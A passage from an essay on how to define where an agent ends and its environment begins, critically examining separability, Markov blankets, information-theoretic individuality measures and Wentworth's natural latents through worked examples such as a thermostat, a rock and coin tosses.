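It is safer to apply the demand to one system at a time. In a given thermostat, "on" is the position of one piece of metal, which is easy to define. This version still excludes the rock, but it amounts to limiting how long a definition in physical terms can be. It also does little to rule out gerrymandered boundaries, since "the left half of the heater and a lamp in the next street" can be defined by position too.

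### Separate parts

We could also restrict the regions themselves. Chalmers requires each component of a computation to have its own region, and a similar rule for agents would have two clauses:

1. The agent and its environment occupy different regions of space.
2. Someone could change the state of either one while leaving the other as it is, and the two would still follow the same rules from there.

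The heated room passes the test because an experimenter could produce every combination of temperature and switch setting by changing the temperature with a hairdryer or ice and setting the switch by hand.

The rock fails as it stands, because "heater on" and "room cold" are both names for states of the whole rock. But a defender could define them using separate parts. Each half of the rock presumably passes through eight different states during the day. "Heater on" could then mean that the left half is in one of its states from hours two, three, six and seven, and "room cold" that the right half is in one of its states from hours one, two, five and six. The heater and the room now have separate regions, and the record still passes all fourteen checks, so the first clause is not enough to exclude the rock.

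The second clause does exclude it. There are 64 ways to combine the left half as it was at one hour with the right half as it was at the same or another hour. For simplicity, we assume that each half goes through its own day regardless of the other, and that the day repeats. If the left half is at hour one and the right half is at hour three, the labels are "heater off" and "room warm", so the heater should stay off. But the left half moves on to hour two, which we labelled "heater on". Both rules hold in only 16 of the 64 combinations, those in which the halves are at the same hour or four hours apart. The "thermostat" fails in the other 48 because the left half doesn't respond to the right half at all.

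The second clause must be loosened, however, because some combinations of states can't be produced. For example, nobody can keep a human brain thinking calmly while the room around it is on fire. We can ask only that the rules hold over a reasonable range of combinations, and someone has to choose that range in advance, as with a list of disturbances.

The rule also does not exclude a boundary around the switch, the heater and a rock on the floor, since this "agent" still follows the thermostat's rules whatever state we put the rock in.

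### Agents without separate parts

Some agents don't occupy a neat region of space. The ants in a colony walk among the things they act on, and a company's staff may work in kitchens that are otherwise unrelated to the company. We could define the colony's region as wherever its ants are, but then we would need to know which ants belong to the colony before we could find the region.

Two agents can also share a region. Chalmers imagines a future computer that runs two complex AI programs at once, and expects it to have two minds. If the programs take turns on the same processor and move around in the same memory, neither has a region of its own. He suggests attributing mental properties to a pair consisting of a physical system and one of the automata it implements, because the hardware alone doesn't determine which mind we mean. The same idea would work for agents, although it makes the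 choice of description part of what an agent is.

For virtual memory, Chalmers proposes a definition in two stages. First we show that the hardware implements a complicated automaton whose components have fixed regions. Then we show mathematically, using the computer's records of where everything is, that this automaton contains the simpler one we care about. The same definition might apply to an ant colony, with individual ants in the first stage and the colony in the second. This seems promising, but all the risk of gerrymandering moves to the second stage, where anything would again qualify if we allowed any mathematical relation.

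Separation is harder still to justify inside an agent. The commenter on Wentworth's post who doubted that agents need a separate world-model and planner was Flint, and a small example shows how his algorithm mixes the two together. A commuter has to decide how many minutes to allow for a drive that takes 60 minutes if there are roadworks and 30 if there aren't. The evidence favours roadworks by two to one, and the cost of being early or late grows with the square of the error. A tidy agent would calculate that roadworks have a probability of two thirds, store that number, and then work out that the best plan is ⅔ × 60 + ⅓ × 30 = 50 minutes. The tangled agent starts with any plan, such as 20 minutes, and repeats these steps:

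1. Pick one of the two models of the road at random.
2. Find the plan that would be best if that model were true.
3. Move the current plan a small fraction of the way towards it, using a larger fraction if the model fits the evidence better (here, twice as large for roadworks).

The plan drifts towards 50 minutes and stays close to it, because the two pulls balance there: 2 × (60 − 50) = 1 × (50 − 30). The agent has never stored the probability of roadworks. That probability would be easy to reconstruct with two models, but with billions of candidate models, a search of the agent's memory would find nothing that represented its overall beliefs.

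Flint thinks it might be very hard to tell from the machine code alone which parts were modelling and which were planning. Another commenter asked whether the current plan, at least, remains a separate item, and it does. An agent might also translate its problem into a different one before searching, as computer scientists do when they convert one hard problem into another. It would then search a model of something that looked nothing like the world.

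These cases count against requiring separate parts *inside* an agent, but not against requiring an agent to be separate from its surroundings, because the tangled commuter is still in a car some distance from the roadworks. If the conjecture's "structure" clause requires distinct components, tangled agents are counterexamples, unless the conjecture covers only efficient agents.

### Markov blankets

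A Markov blanket separates variables by what they tell us about each other, so the parts don't need to be separate in space. Let *I* be the variables inside, *B* the blanket and *O* the variables outside. The condition is

*P*(*I*, *O* | *B*) = *P*(*I* | *B*) × *P*(*O* | *B*).

Once we know the state of a Markov blanket, learning about what is outside it doesn't help us predict what is inside. In a network whose arrows show which variables directly influence which, a variable's smallest blanket consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents.

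Suppose seven people stand in a row and pass on a rumour, each hearing it only from the person before. Let *X*₁ to *X*₇ be what each of them hears. The probability of the whole sequence is

*P*(*x*₁) *P*(*x*₂|*x*₁) *P*(*x*₃|*x*₂) *P*(*x*₄|*x*₃) *P*(*x*₅|*x*₄) *P*(*x*₆|*x*₅) *P*(*x*₇|*x*₆).

The fourth person's version, *x*₄, appears in only two of these factors, *P*(*x*₄|*x*₃) and *P*(*x*₅|*x*₄). If we know what the third and fifth people heard, those two factors depend on *x*₄ alone, so the expression splits into a part about *X*₄ and a part about everyone else. *X*₃ and *X*₅ therefore form a blanket around *X*₄. The table gives the smallest blankets of some other groups.

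| Inside | Blanket | Outside |
|---|---|---|
| *X*₄ | *X*₃, *X*₅ | *X*₁, *X*₂, *X*₆, *X*₇ |
| *X*₁ | *X*₂ | *X*₃ to *X*₇ |
| *X*₃, *X*₄, *X*₅ | *X*₂, *X*₆ | *X*₁, *X*₇ |
| *X*₁, *X*₇ | *X*₂, *X*₆ | *X*₃, *X*₄, *X*₅ |
| *X*₂, *X*₆ | *X*₁, *X*₃, *X*₅, *X*₇ | *X*₄ |
| *X*₂, *X*₄, *X*₆ | *X*₁, *X*₃, *X*₅, *X*₇ | nothing |

Seven variables form 127 non-empty groups. For 70 of them, the smallest blanket leaves at least one variable outside. For the other 57, the condition holds trivially because nothing is left out. So every group has a blanket, including the two people at opposite ends of the row, and nobody would call that pair an agent. The seven variables could also be the state of one isolated rock at seven successive hours, and then the blanket around *X*₄ would enclose the rock's state at a single hour.

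Andy Clark's *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket* points out that one variable can lie inside many blankets, and that blankets can nest inside larger blankets, as cells do inside organs. A Markov boundary is a blanket that contains no smaller blanket for the same variable. Using only Markov boundaries removes the redundant blankets, but someone still has to choose which variables go inside.

*Understanding Agency Through Markov Blankets* accepts that a statistical boundary doesn't make something an agent, because a rock has clear boundaries that usually last longer than those of living things. A commenter disagreed about how robust the rock's boundaries are. Hitting a rock with a hammer destroys its blanket, but a person hit with a hammer is injured and still exists. The person also acts on the world to stay in one piece. This is a real difference in how the two respond to disturbance, but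 both had a blanket to begin with.

### Blankets in models and blankets in the world

Markov blankets became popular in discussions of agents through the free energy principle, a framework developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston. It holds that living systems minimise free energy, which roughly measures how poorly their expectations fit what they sense. Supporters have used blankets to mark the boundaries of cells, minds, species and the biosphere. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) argue that much of this work confuses two kinds of blanket. A "Pearl blanket", named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is part of a model and helps somebody make inferences. A "Friston blanket" is supposed to be a real boundary in the world. They compare the first to a contour line on a map and the second to a river.

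The main example of a Friston blanket comes from a simulation of a "primordial soup" that Friston published in 2013. It works like this:

1. Particles move around in a thick fluid and affect nearby particles through mechanical and electrochemical forces. A third of them can't affect others electrochemically.
2. At the end of the run, a table records which particles affect which electrochemically.
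3. The eight most densely connected variables in this table become the "internal states".
4. Their parents, children and children's other parents become the blanket, and everything else becomes "external".
5. Blanket states with external parents become "sensory", and the remaining blanket states become "active".

The result looks like a cell with a membrane, but Bruineberg and colleagues note that the forces act mostly over short distances in a dense soup, so it isn't surprising that the blanket surrounds the inside. The table also leaves out the mechanical forces, and a different threshold for what counts as a connection would have produced a different table. The number eight was also a choice. The simulation shows that a blanket can look like a membrane, but it is weak evidence that the soup divided itself.

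They also show that a blanket can include the wrong things. When a doctor taps a patient's knee, the hammer activates neurons in the spine, which make the leg kick. The patient can also activate those neurons by deciding to move. Suppose the inside is the patient's motor command. Its child is the activity of the spinal neurons, and the hammer is another parent of that activity. The hammer therefore belongs to the patient's blanket, and by Friston's rules it counts as one of the patient's sensory states. Similarly, in the heated room, the switch and an open window both influence the next temperature, so the window is part of the switch's blanket. Including the window makes sense for inference, because if the room has cooled and we learn that the window was shut, we can conclude that the heater was probably off. But it is strange to treat the window as part of the thermostat's boundary.

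One could reply that the model of the knee is too crude. The hammer strikes a tendon, which stretches a muscle, which sends a signal along a nerve. If we add these steps, the blanket contains the nerve signal instead of the hammer, which is much more sensible. Bruineberg and colleagues use this reply to support their other objection, that blankets depend on the model. We can always look for a cause even closer to the brain, and which model is best depends on the data and the question. They conclude that we can't find an agent's boundary simply by detecting a blanket. Someone who still wants to do so could claim that the world literally is a network, that blankets represent real features of the world, or that modelling the world as a network is merely useful. They think the first two claims have similar problems and the third is less problematic but less interesting.

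Several commentaries appeared alongside their article. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (Seth, Korbak and Tschantz, 2022) welcomes the distinction but prefers a continuum between useful tools and real boundaries to a sharp division. *The emperor has no blanket!* (2022) takes the criticism further and argues that even if we accept Friston blankets, they don't achieve what their supporters claim. Another commentator thought that we shouldn't expect a general theory of agents to provide a single boundary, and that relying on extra assumptions isn't arbitrary. That seems fair, since a company and its departments may all be agents. But then the extra assumptions exclude most of the gerrymandered boundaries, since conditional independence excludes very few.

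### Agents that move and exchange matter

Abram Demski (2023), in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*, presents an objection from Sam Eisenstat that applies even if the model is a good one. In the example, a mouse is in the middle of a corridor of five squares. It steps left if a light flashes and right otherwise. The variables are the contents of each square at each moment. A blanket is a fixed set of variables, so we have to choose in advance which squares are inside it after the mouse moves. If we include both the second and the fourth, one of them won't contain the mouse. If we include only one, the mouse will sometimes be outside. The problem is general, because nearly everything we call an agent moves in response to its surroundings.

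Waiting to see which way the mouse goes doesn't help, because a blanket describes how variables depend on each other before we know their values. Once we know every value, no variable can give us new information about another, so every set of variables is trivially a blanket. Demski allows that we could use a single variable for "the mouse, wherever it is". But we can define that variable only if we have already identified the mouse, and then we don't need a blanket to find it.

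Wentworth replied that this notion of a blanket is too narrow, because a blanket can also consist of new variables that we calculate from those in the original model, such as the temperature of the skin, wherever the skin is. Demski accepted this and marked his post "no longer endorsed". In the discussion below *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*, Eisenstat was only partly satisfied, because blankets of the new kind don't have to fit the causes in the original model, and it may then be hard to say what counts as an agent's input or output. Wentworth agreed that the simplest version lacks something to do with "where the agent is".

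If we can calculate blanket variables from the physical ones in any way we like, we can also use the rock's "heater" again, since it too is a function of physical variables. We have to allow "the temperature of the skin, wherever the skin is" but forbid "one if the rock is in s2, s3, s6 or s7". One commenter proposed accepting a high-level variable only if interventions on it match interventions on the physical variables. That would help, but experiments with neural networks have shown that an unrestricted map can do well on a similar test.

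Exchange of matter makes the problem worse. An oxygen atom is outside a person, then in her blood, and then outside again, so if the variables describe atoms, no fixed set of them is the person. No fixed set works if they describe places either, because she moves. Another commenter on *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* argued that blankets can move and can represent such exchanges. On this view, a blanket only sets out where an object might be, and the object is defined by how the blanket's statistics develop over time. This is a reasonable way to describe a person, but it identifies her mostly by the statistics rather than by the blanket. The commenter also claimed that the variables shared by several blankets form a blanket themselves. Demski gave a counterexample with nine variables, and the row of seven people provides a simpler one. The smallest blanket of *X*₁ is *X*₂ and that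 of *X*₇ is *X*₆. These blankets share no variables, and an empty set of variables doesn't separate the two ends of the row from the middle.

### A blanket around a search process

Wentworth uses Markov blankets for something more modest, which is to find a component inside a system that someone has already marked out. His search process deals with the rest of the system only through a goal and a plan, which therefore form a blanket around it. In terms of information, this means

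*I*(search; rest | goal, plan) ≈ 0,

where the left-hand side is the number of bits that the search process's workings and the rest of the system reveal about each other once we know the goal and the plan. Suppose a navigation program considers thousands of routes to the airport. If we know the destination and the chosen route, the rest of the program should tell us nothing more about the routes it rejected.

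The condition is approximate because real components are never perfectly isolated. In Wentworth's example, a cosmic ray might flip a bit in a brain's world-model. This doesn't matter if the flip carries no information about the outside, as when it happens one time in a hundred regardless of what is going on there. Suppose instead that an outside switch is on half the time, and that the bit flips one time in a hundred when the switch is on and never when it is off. The bit then carries about 0.005 bits of information about the switch. Somebody has to decide whether that is close enough to zero, but the decision is easy if a well-isolated component leaks thousandths of a bit and a poorly isolated one leaks thousands of bits.

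One difficulty is that the blanket may be much larger than a goal and a plan, because a search process usually needs to query the world-model, and the blanket must include those queries and their results. The navigation program, for example, has to look up how long each road takes, and the results reveal a lot about the routes it considered. Flint's tangled agent is the extreme case, because its modelling and planning exchange information at every step.

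This use of blankets is much less vulnerable to the triviality argument than Friston's. Any component has some blanket, as the row of seven people shows, but few components have a small one through which a goal goes in and a plan comes out. We can also test whether the input is a goal by changing it and seeing whether the plan changes to suit it. But the definition doesn't help us find the agent's outer boundary, and Wentworth doesn't claim that it does.

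### Measures that search for the boundary

Other researchers have tried to calculate where the boundary should go. David Krakauer, Nils Bertschinger and colleagues proposed in *The information theory of individuality* (2020) that an individual is a collection of parts that carries information from its own past into its future. Let *S* be a candidate individual and *E* its environment. Everything that the present tells us about the candidate's next state divides into two terms:

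*I*(*Sₜ*, *Eₜ*; *Sₜ*₊₁) = *I*(*Sₜ*; *Sₜ*₊₁) + *I*(*Eₜ*; *Sₜ*₊₁ | *Sₜ*).

The first term measures how much information the candidate's present state gives about its next one, and the second measures how much the environment adds. A high first term indicates what Krakauer and colleagues call an organismal individual, while a high second term indicates one that the environment drives. They also define a colonial form, which measures how much the candidate's state adds once we know the environment. In principle, we could calculate these quantities for every possible boundary and keep the best. This could identify individuals, such as ant colonies, that a rule about regions would miss because they have no membrane and are scattered over space.

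In the heated room, if all twenty states are equally likely, we can't predict the switch's next setting at all from its present one, but we can predict it exactly from the temperature, so the first term is 0 and the second is 1 bit. Once the room has settled, the switch alternates between on and off. We can then predict its next setting exactly from its present one, so the first term is 1 bit and the second is 0. By this measure, the same switch can be entirely driven or entirely self-determined, depending on the conditions under which we measure it. A mark on a rock that could equally well be long or short, and that never changes, always gets the full bit in the first term, so the measure is better at finding things that persist than things that steer. Krakauer and colleagues' paper is theoretical, and applying the measure to a real system would mean choosing among many boundaries, since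 even twenty variables form more than a million groups.

Biehl requires every part of an entity to make every other part more probable, and he turns this condition into a calculation. We split a pattern into pieces and divide the probability of the whole pattern by the product of the probabilities of the pieces. The base-two logarithm of the result is the pattern's "specific local integration" for that split. We repeat this for every possible split, and the lowest value is the pattern's "complete local integration". If this value is above zero, the pattern is an entity.

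One of his test cases consists of two independent variables that never change, like two coins lying on a table, each equally likely to show heads or tails. The pattern "the first coin shows heads at three successive moments" has a probability of ½. Dividing it into three separate moments gives a product of ⅛, so the ratio of the whole to the product is 4, or 2 bits. Dividing it into one moment and the other two gives a product of ¼, or 1 bit, which is the minimum. Because this minimum is above zero, the coin's history is an entity. If we add the second coin's history, we can divide the pattern between the coins. The probability of the whole then equals the product, the result is zero, and the pair is not an entity. This agrees with common sense, and the calculation doesn't require anyone to specify the boundary between the coins.

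Biehl also addresses the problem raised by Eisenstat's moving mouse, five years before the post about it. He argues that an entity must be able to pass from some variables to others and to occupy different variables in different histories. A set of patterns meets both requirements, while a fixed set of variables meets neither. He adds that Friston's blankets, as formulated at the time, don't determine which entity is which after two entities collide.

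So far, Biehl has applied the measure only to two very small systems, one with the two unchanging variables and one with a similar pair that interact slightly. He says that large systems would be infeasible without significant approximations. A pattern with only twenty parts has trillions of possible divisions, and there are many patterns to check. The thesis defines action and perception for entities but not the pursuit of goals, so an entity is only a candidate for being an agent. An ordinary rock would presumably qualify, as a soap bubble does. The rock's "heater" would not, because it is a disjunction of unrelated patterns and not a pattern itself. But this result depends on the choice of variables, and someone who started with "heater" as a basic variable would get a different answer.

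Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, take the inputs and outputs as given and ask what happens between them. They describe three classes of system:

- A Class I system has no memory. Its output is its input multiplied by some factor, plus noise, so we could work backwards from the output to the input.
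- A Class II system changes its input in a way that we can't reverse, and may remember past inputs, but it follows a fixed rule.
- A Class III system changes its own rule as a result of its past outputs: 𝒯ₜ₊₁ = 𝒢(𝒯ₜ, *R*ₜ), where 𝒯 is the rule that turns inputs into outputs, *R* is the output and 𝒢 says how the rule adapts.

They hold that only Class III systems can be agents, although being in Class III isn't enough. They tested the idea by simulating a "thermostatic switch", a memristor (an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltage or current it has already received), and a memristor that also adjusted its own sensitivity. When they gradually raised the input frequency from 0.1 to 10 cycles per second, the switch's response stayed constant and the ordinary memristor's settled down, but the adaptive memristor became more sensitive after about thirty seconds. When the input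 jumped between two values, only the adaptive memristor's delay kept growing.

In these simulations, the measurements distinguish three devices designed to differ, which is a fairly easy test. The results for thermostats are less convincing. The simulated switch flips at regular intervals whatever its input is, so it is a timer. Kagan and colleagues put on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, but these are usually two names for the same thing. In the heated room, a switch that has just turned on could have read any of the five temperatures from 15 to 19 degrees, so we can't recover the reading from the output. By their definition, then, the thermostat shouldn't be in Class I.

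The line between Class II and Class III is also partly a matter of description. Kagan and colleagues say that an ordinary memristor follows a fixed rule even though its resistance changes, because the equation for the change stays the same. But the adaptive memristor's sensitivity also changes according to equations that stay the same. If we count its sensitivity as part of its state, it follows one longer, fixed rule and drops to Class II. The same applies to recurrent neural networks, which feed their own activity back into themselves. Kagan and colleagues list them in Class III, although a trained network's weights may never change again. And if we count adjustable sensitivity as a changing rule, a leather shoe seems to belong in Class III too, because each bend makes the next one a little easier.

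## Natural abstractions as a source of boundaries

A rule about separate parts or Markov blankets excludes the rock's "heater" only if nobody lists it as a variable to begin with. John Wentworth has proposed that the way information spreads through the world makes some variables better than others, so very different observers would settle on roughly the same ones. If he is right, we have a reason that doesn't depend on anyone's taste or language to reject premises 3 and 4, which allow any region and any collection of states.

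### Information that matters far away

*Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* sets out Wentworth's hypothesis that, for most systems, the information relevant far away can be written down in many fewer numbers than the system itself. These short summaries, according to the hypothesis, are the concepts people typically use. Wentworth also expects a wide variety of minds to learn approximately the same summaries.

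"Far away" can mean later in time as well as distant in space. In a box of gas, collisions soon scramble the motions of the individual molecules, but the average energy stays the same. Anyone predicting the state of the gas a minute from now, even an alien with no word for temperature, therefore needs its energy and can ignore nearly everything else.

This basis for naturalness differs from Lewis's, which made "switched on" less natural because it has no short physical definition. On Wentworth's account "switched on" is a good variable, because whether the heater in a given room is on affects the wiring, the air and eventually the fuel bill. Whether the rock on the hillside is in one of the states s2, s3, s6 or s7 makes no such difference to anything else.

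Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, cite how children learn words as evidence for natural abstractions. Suppose a child knows twenty objects and a new word could apply to any collection of them. The word then has 2²⁰ possible meanings, more than a million. Each example only halves that number, so the child would need an example for each of the twenty objects. But children learn words from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down the candidates before they heard the word. This is good evidence that humans share a short list of candidate concepts. It is weaker evidence that aliens would share that list, because humans also have the same kind of brain.

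### Mediation and redundancy

A latent variable is one that a model uses to explain its observations without observing it directly. Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be two observed parts of the world. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent variable Λ natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: *P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) × *P*(*X*₂ | Λ). Once we know Λ, neither part tells us anything more about the other.
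- Redundancy: Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂) for some functions *f*₁ and *f*₂. Either part alone is enough to work out Λ.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium nearly meets both conditions. It can be measured from any large enough chunk of the gas, and apart from the temperature, the details of two chunks are unrelated if the chunks are not too close together.

Real cases rarely meet these conditions exactly, so each condition has an approximate version that allows a small error *ε*, measured in bits. Mediation becomes *I*(*X*₁; *X*₂ | Λ) ≤ *ε*, where the left-hand side is the information the parts still share once we know Λ. Redundancy becomes *H*(Λ | *X*₁) ≤ *ε* and *H*(Λ | *X*₂) ≤ *ε*, where *H* is the average uncertainty about Λ that remains after we observe one part.

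Either condition is easy to meet alone. A complete copy of *X*₁ satisfies mediation, because knowing the copy leaves nothing more to learn about *X*₁. A constant satisfies redundancy, because its value is known without observing anything. Meeting both is harder, because the variable must contain everything the parts have in common and nothing else.

### A thousand tosses of a coin

Suppose someone tosses a coin 1,000 times, and its unknown bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. *X*₁ is the first 500 tosses and *X*₂ is the other 500. The halves share about 3.4 bits of information, because many heads in the first half make many heads in the second half more likely. The table shows how well four variables meet the two conditions, with approximate figures in bits.

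| Variable | Uncertainty left after seeing one half | Information the halves still share |
|---|---|---|
| A constant | 0 | 3.4 |
| Whether the coin favours heads | 0.06 | 2.5 |
| The bias, sorted into ten equal bands | 0.44 | 0.6 |
| Whether the number of heads is odd or even | 1.00 | 4.4 |

Given the exact bias, the halves would be completely independent, but we can't learn the bias exactly from any number of tosses. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* therefore treats the bias of a die as a natural latent only "to reasonable precision". In our example, we can usually estimate the bias to within four or five percentage points from 500 tosses, so ten bands are a sensible compromise. More tosses would not remove the errors, because we would need narrower bands to make the halves independent. But the errors would matter less, because the halves would share more information.

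Parity, which is whether the number of heads is odd or even, fails badly. It depends on every toss, so after seeing 500 of them, odd and even are still equally likely. Even 999 are not enough, because if the coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, there are still 0.97 bits of uncertainty about the last toss. Parity is also worse than a constant at mediation, because knowing it creates a connection between the two halves that didn't exist before. If the total is even and the first half has an odd number of heads, the second half must too.

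Grouping the tosses into halves matters because a single toss reveals hardly anything about the bias, so redundancy would fail if we treated the tosses as 1,000 separate parts. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* recommends grouping them into two or three chunks for this reason. Another option is weak redundancy, which requires only that we can recover the variable when any one part is left out. The bias then passes even when each toss is a separate part, and parity still fails.

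### Translating between observers

Suppose Alice and Bob have different models of the same two parts of the world. Alice wants to be sure that anyone who knows the value of Bob's latent variable can work out the value of hers, whatever variable he uses. Wentworth and Lorell prove that she can be sure exactly if hers is natural, given three assumptions:

1. Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to everything they might observe in *X*₁ and *X*₂.
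2. They agree on how to divide what they observe into *X*₁ and *X*₂.
3. Each of their latent variables satisfies mediation.

If Alice's variable is natural, it equals both *f*₁(*X*₁) and *f*₂(*X*₂). Once we fix Bob's variable, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent, so *f*₁(*X*₁) and *f*₂(*X*₂) are independent too. But the two are always equal, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it has a single possible value. So fixing Bob's variable also fixes Alice's, which is why being natural is enough.

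Being natural is also necessary for Alice's guarantee. Bob can use *X*₁ itself as his latent variable, since a complete copy of one part satisfies mediation. For the guarantee to cover this case, Alice's variable must be a function of *X*₁. Bob could also use *X*₂, so her variable must be a function of *X*₂ as well, which is the redundancy condition.

The result also holds approximately. If Bob's variable has a mediation error of *ε*₁ and Alice's has a redundancy error of *ε*₂, his determines hers to within *ε*₁ + 2*ε*₂ bits. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, a coin is tossed in two batches of 1,000. The batches nearly always have the same median (mostly heads or mostly tails), so the median's redundancy error is 0.058 bits. The coin's bias must therefore determine the median to within about 0.12 bits.

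If Alice's and Bob's variables are both natural, each determines the other, so they differ only in how their values are labelled. This is a much better answer to Goodman's "grue" than one based on word length, because the two observers' languages needn't have anything in common. But the theorem doesn't show that Bob will use a natural variable. If he memorises all of *X*₁, we can calculate Alice's variable from what he knows, even if he has never thought of it.

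Wentworth and Lorell expect minds to use natural latents for two reasons. A natural latent is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation, so a mind with limited capacity would tend to store it. It is also the largest variable that satisfies redundancy, so a mind that can't rely on any single observation would tend to track it. These reasons are plausible but not part of the proof. *Natural Abstractions*, a critique of the research programme, likewise separates the claim that minds learn similar abstractions from any particular mathematical description of those abstractions.

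Another theorem concerns stochastic latents, a looser kind that may contain random noise. For these, redundancy requires only that the second part adds almost nothing to what the first reveals about the variable. The coin's exact bias does fairly well on this version, since the second half adds about half a bit. Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved that a good deterministic latent exists wherever a good stochastic one does, but Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a mistake. In August 2026, Lorell announced a new proof in *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*. He had spent about a month getting language models to write it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A commenter who had formalised the conjecture independently confirmed that the proof also covered his version.

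The new theorem is still weak in practice. Lorell first proved that the total error grows by a factor of at most 1,771, and a later version reduced this to 96. The exact bias of the coin has a total stochastic error of about one bit, so the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with an error of at most 96 bits. A constant already has an error of only 3.4 bits. Lorell's numerical tests suggest that the true factor is about 2, which would make the theorem much more useful.

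### When no good latent exists

Many systems have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if some fact can be determined from either part alone and the parts are otherwise unrelated. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and shouts the result to a friend, who mishears it one time in ten, and both write down the result. Their records share 0.53 bits of information, so using a constant as the latent gives a total error of 0.53 bits. Using a copy of the first person's record gives an error of 0.47 bits, because that much uncertainty about the first record remains after seeing the friend's. No other function of the two records does better, and neither of these is an interesting description of the system.

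A copy of one variable or a constant can always serve as the latent. *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* shows that for any two variables, one of these options has an error no larger than the smallest of *I*(*X*; *Y*), *H*(*X* | *Y*) and *H*(*Y* | *X*). Harwood and Gillen also searched numerically for the best deterministic latents in one family of distributions, and found a copy when the variables were strongly correlated and a constant when they weren't. So saying that a system has an approximate natural latent means little unless the error is well below this limit. The ten bands for the coin meet this standard, with a total error of about 1.5 bits compared with 3.4 for the constant.

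A single latent can also fail because different parts share different things. Suppose there are two houses with two rooms each. The weather affects all four rooms, and each house's boiler affects only its own two. If Λ is the weather, rooms in the same house remain correlated because they share a boiler. If Λ also includes the boilers, it can't be fully determined from a room in one house, because the other house's boiler doesn't affect that room. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation handles this by allowing a separate variable for each group of parts. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* explains that two observers whose models have perfect scores in this theory will agree about each variable taken together with the more widely shared ones above it. Wentworth and Lorell's result that natural latents match is a special case. Condensation might suit companies and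 their departments, which share some variables across the whole firm and others only within an office.

### The labels on the rock

In the heated room, "heater on" nearly meets both conditions. We can tell whether the heater is on from either the current in the wire or the glow of the element. Once we know that, the details of one barely help us predict the details of the other.

For the rock described as a thermostat, let the observed parts be its left and right halves at a random hour of the recorded day. Each half is in a different state every hour, so we can work out the hour from either one, and the labels from the hour. "Heater on" therefore satisfies redundancy. But it fails mediation, because the halves share three bits of information, enough to identify which of eight hours it is, and "heater on" accounts for only one bit. Adding "room cold" accounts for another, which still leaves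 one. The hour itself is the variable that meets both conditions. Someone who tracked the hour could calculate the state of the "heater" but would have no reason to, so the natural description of the rock is as a clock.

The labels do even worse after the recorded day, when the rock enters states that aren't on the list. If someone labels those states one at a time without any rule, "heater on" depends on the exact state of the whole rock, much as parity depends on every toss. Examining half the rock then gives almost no information about whether the label applies.

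However, the theorem assumes that the observers have already agreed on the parts, and the parts can be gerrymandered. Suppose the rock goes through the same states every day, and a defender of the thermostat description observes only the "heater" label now and the "heater" label four hours later. The labels repeat every four hours, so the two observations always match. Either one reveals whether the "heater" is on, and once that is known, neither gives any more information about the other. "Heater on" is therefore an exact natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture the parts as separated in space or time. These two observations are separated in time, though the mathematics doesn't require any separation.

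Wentworth's informal idea of natural abstractions offers a partial answer. In the comments on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he describes them as information that is relevant to many different things in many different places. We can read the temperature of a gas from almost any chunk of it, but the rock's "heater" is a natural latent only for an observer who sees the rock through labels made for the purpose. If we look at the halves of the rock directly, the natural latent is the hour instead. So we could require a variable to be a good natural latent under many ways of dividing the world into regions of space and time. Someone would still have to choose those regions, and should do so before anyone proposes labels.

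People can also make a variable natural by using it. If a casino took bets on whether the number of heads was odd or even, the result would affect hundreds of bank accounts, and parity would become useful for predicting many other things. A commenter made this point about concepts that influential agents use. Wentworth agreed, and added that a variable can become natural without agents. For example, much of a tree's genetic sequence is useful for predicting things far away when there are many similar trees, but it wouldn't be if only one tree were left.

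### Whether different minds converge

Wentworth and Lorell say there is already ample evidence of convergence between humans, between humans and AI, and between AI systems. For AI systems, they cite the successful merging of separate neural networks and a 2024 paper by Huh and colleagues on the "Platonic representation hypothesis", the idea that different networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. More recent work suggests that this convergence is narrower than it first appeared.

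*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Their internal representations are similar mainly in the layers that process the input, before the model settles on an answer. The similarity is strongest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning fails. A baseline of models with random weights indicates that part of the similarity comes from shared architecture. The paper attributes the rest to the shared statistics of the training data and does not treat it as evidence of a common model of reality.

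That last inference seems too quick. The paper itself compares the result to how different mammals' brains develop similar edge detectors because natural images everywhere have similar statistics. Wentworth predicts roughly this, that different minds will find the same regularities in the same surroundings. But language models learn from text that humans wrote using human concepts, so their agreement is weak evidence about minds with other sources of information. Agreement about inputs also doesn't show that the models share anything like a planner, which the structure clause of the agent-like structure conjecture would require.

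The result also depends on how researchers measure similarity, as *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes. According to EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?*, researchers there corrected biases in existing measures and applied the corrected measures to language, vision and video models. They found local convergence but not global alignment, which roughly means that models agree about which things are similar to each other but not about how everything fits together. Local agreement might be enough for concepts like "dog", but it is less than the Platonic hypothesis claims.

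Humans don't always converge on the same abstractions either. One commenter on Wentworth's post described traditional Polynesian navigators, who track the position of a third, sometimes imaginary, island while sailing between two others. Western anthropologists had great difficulty understanding this, and some thought the third island was a refuge for emergencies. Another commenter distinguished the "useful abstraction hypothesis" that short summaries work well from the "unique abstraction hypothesis" that only one good set of them exists. The success of science supports the first hypothesis much better than the second.

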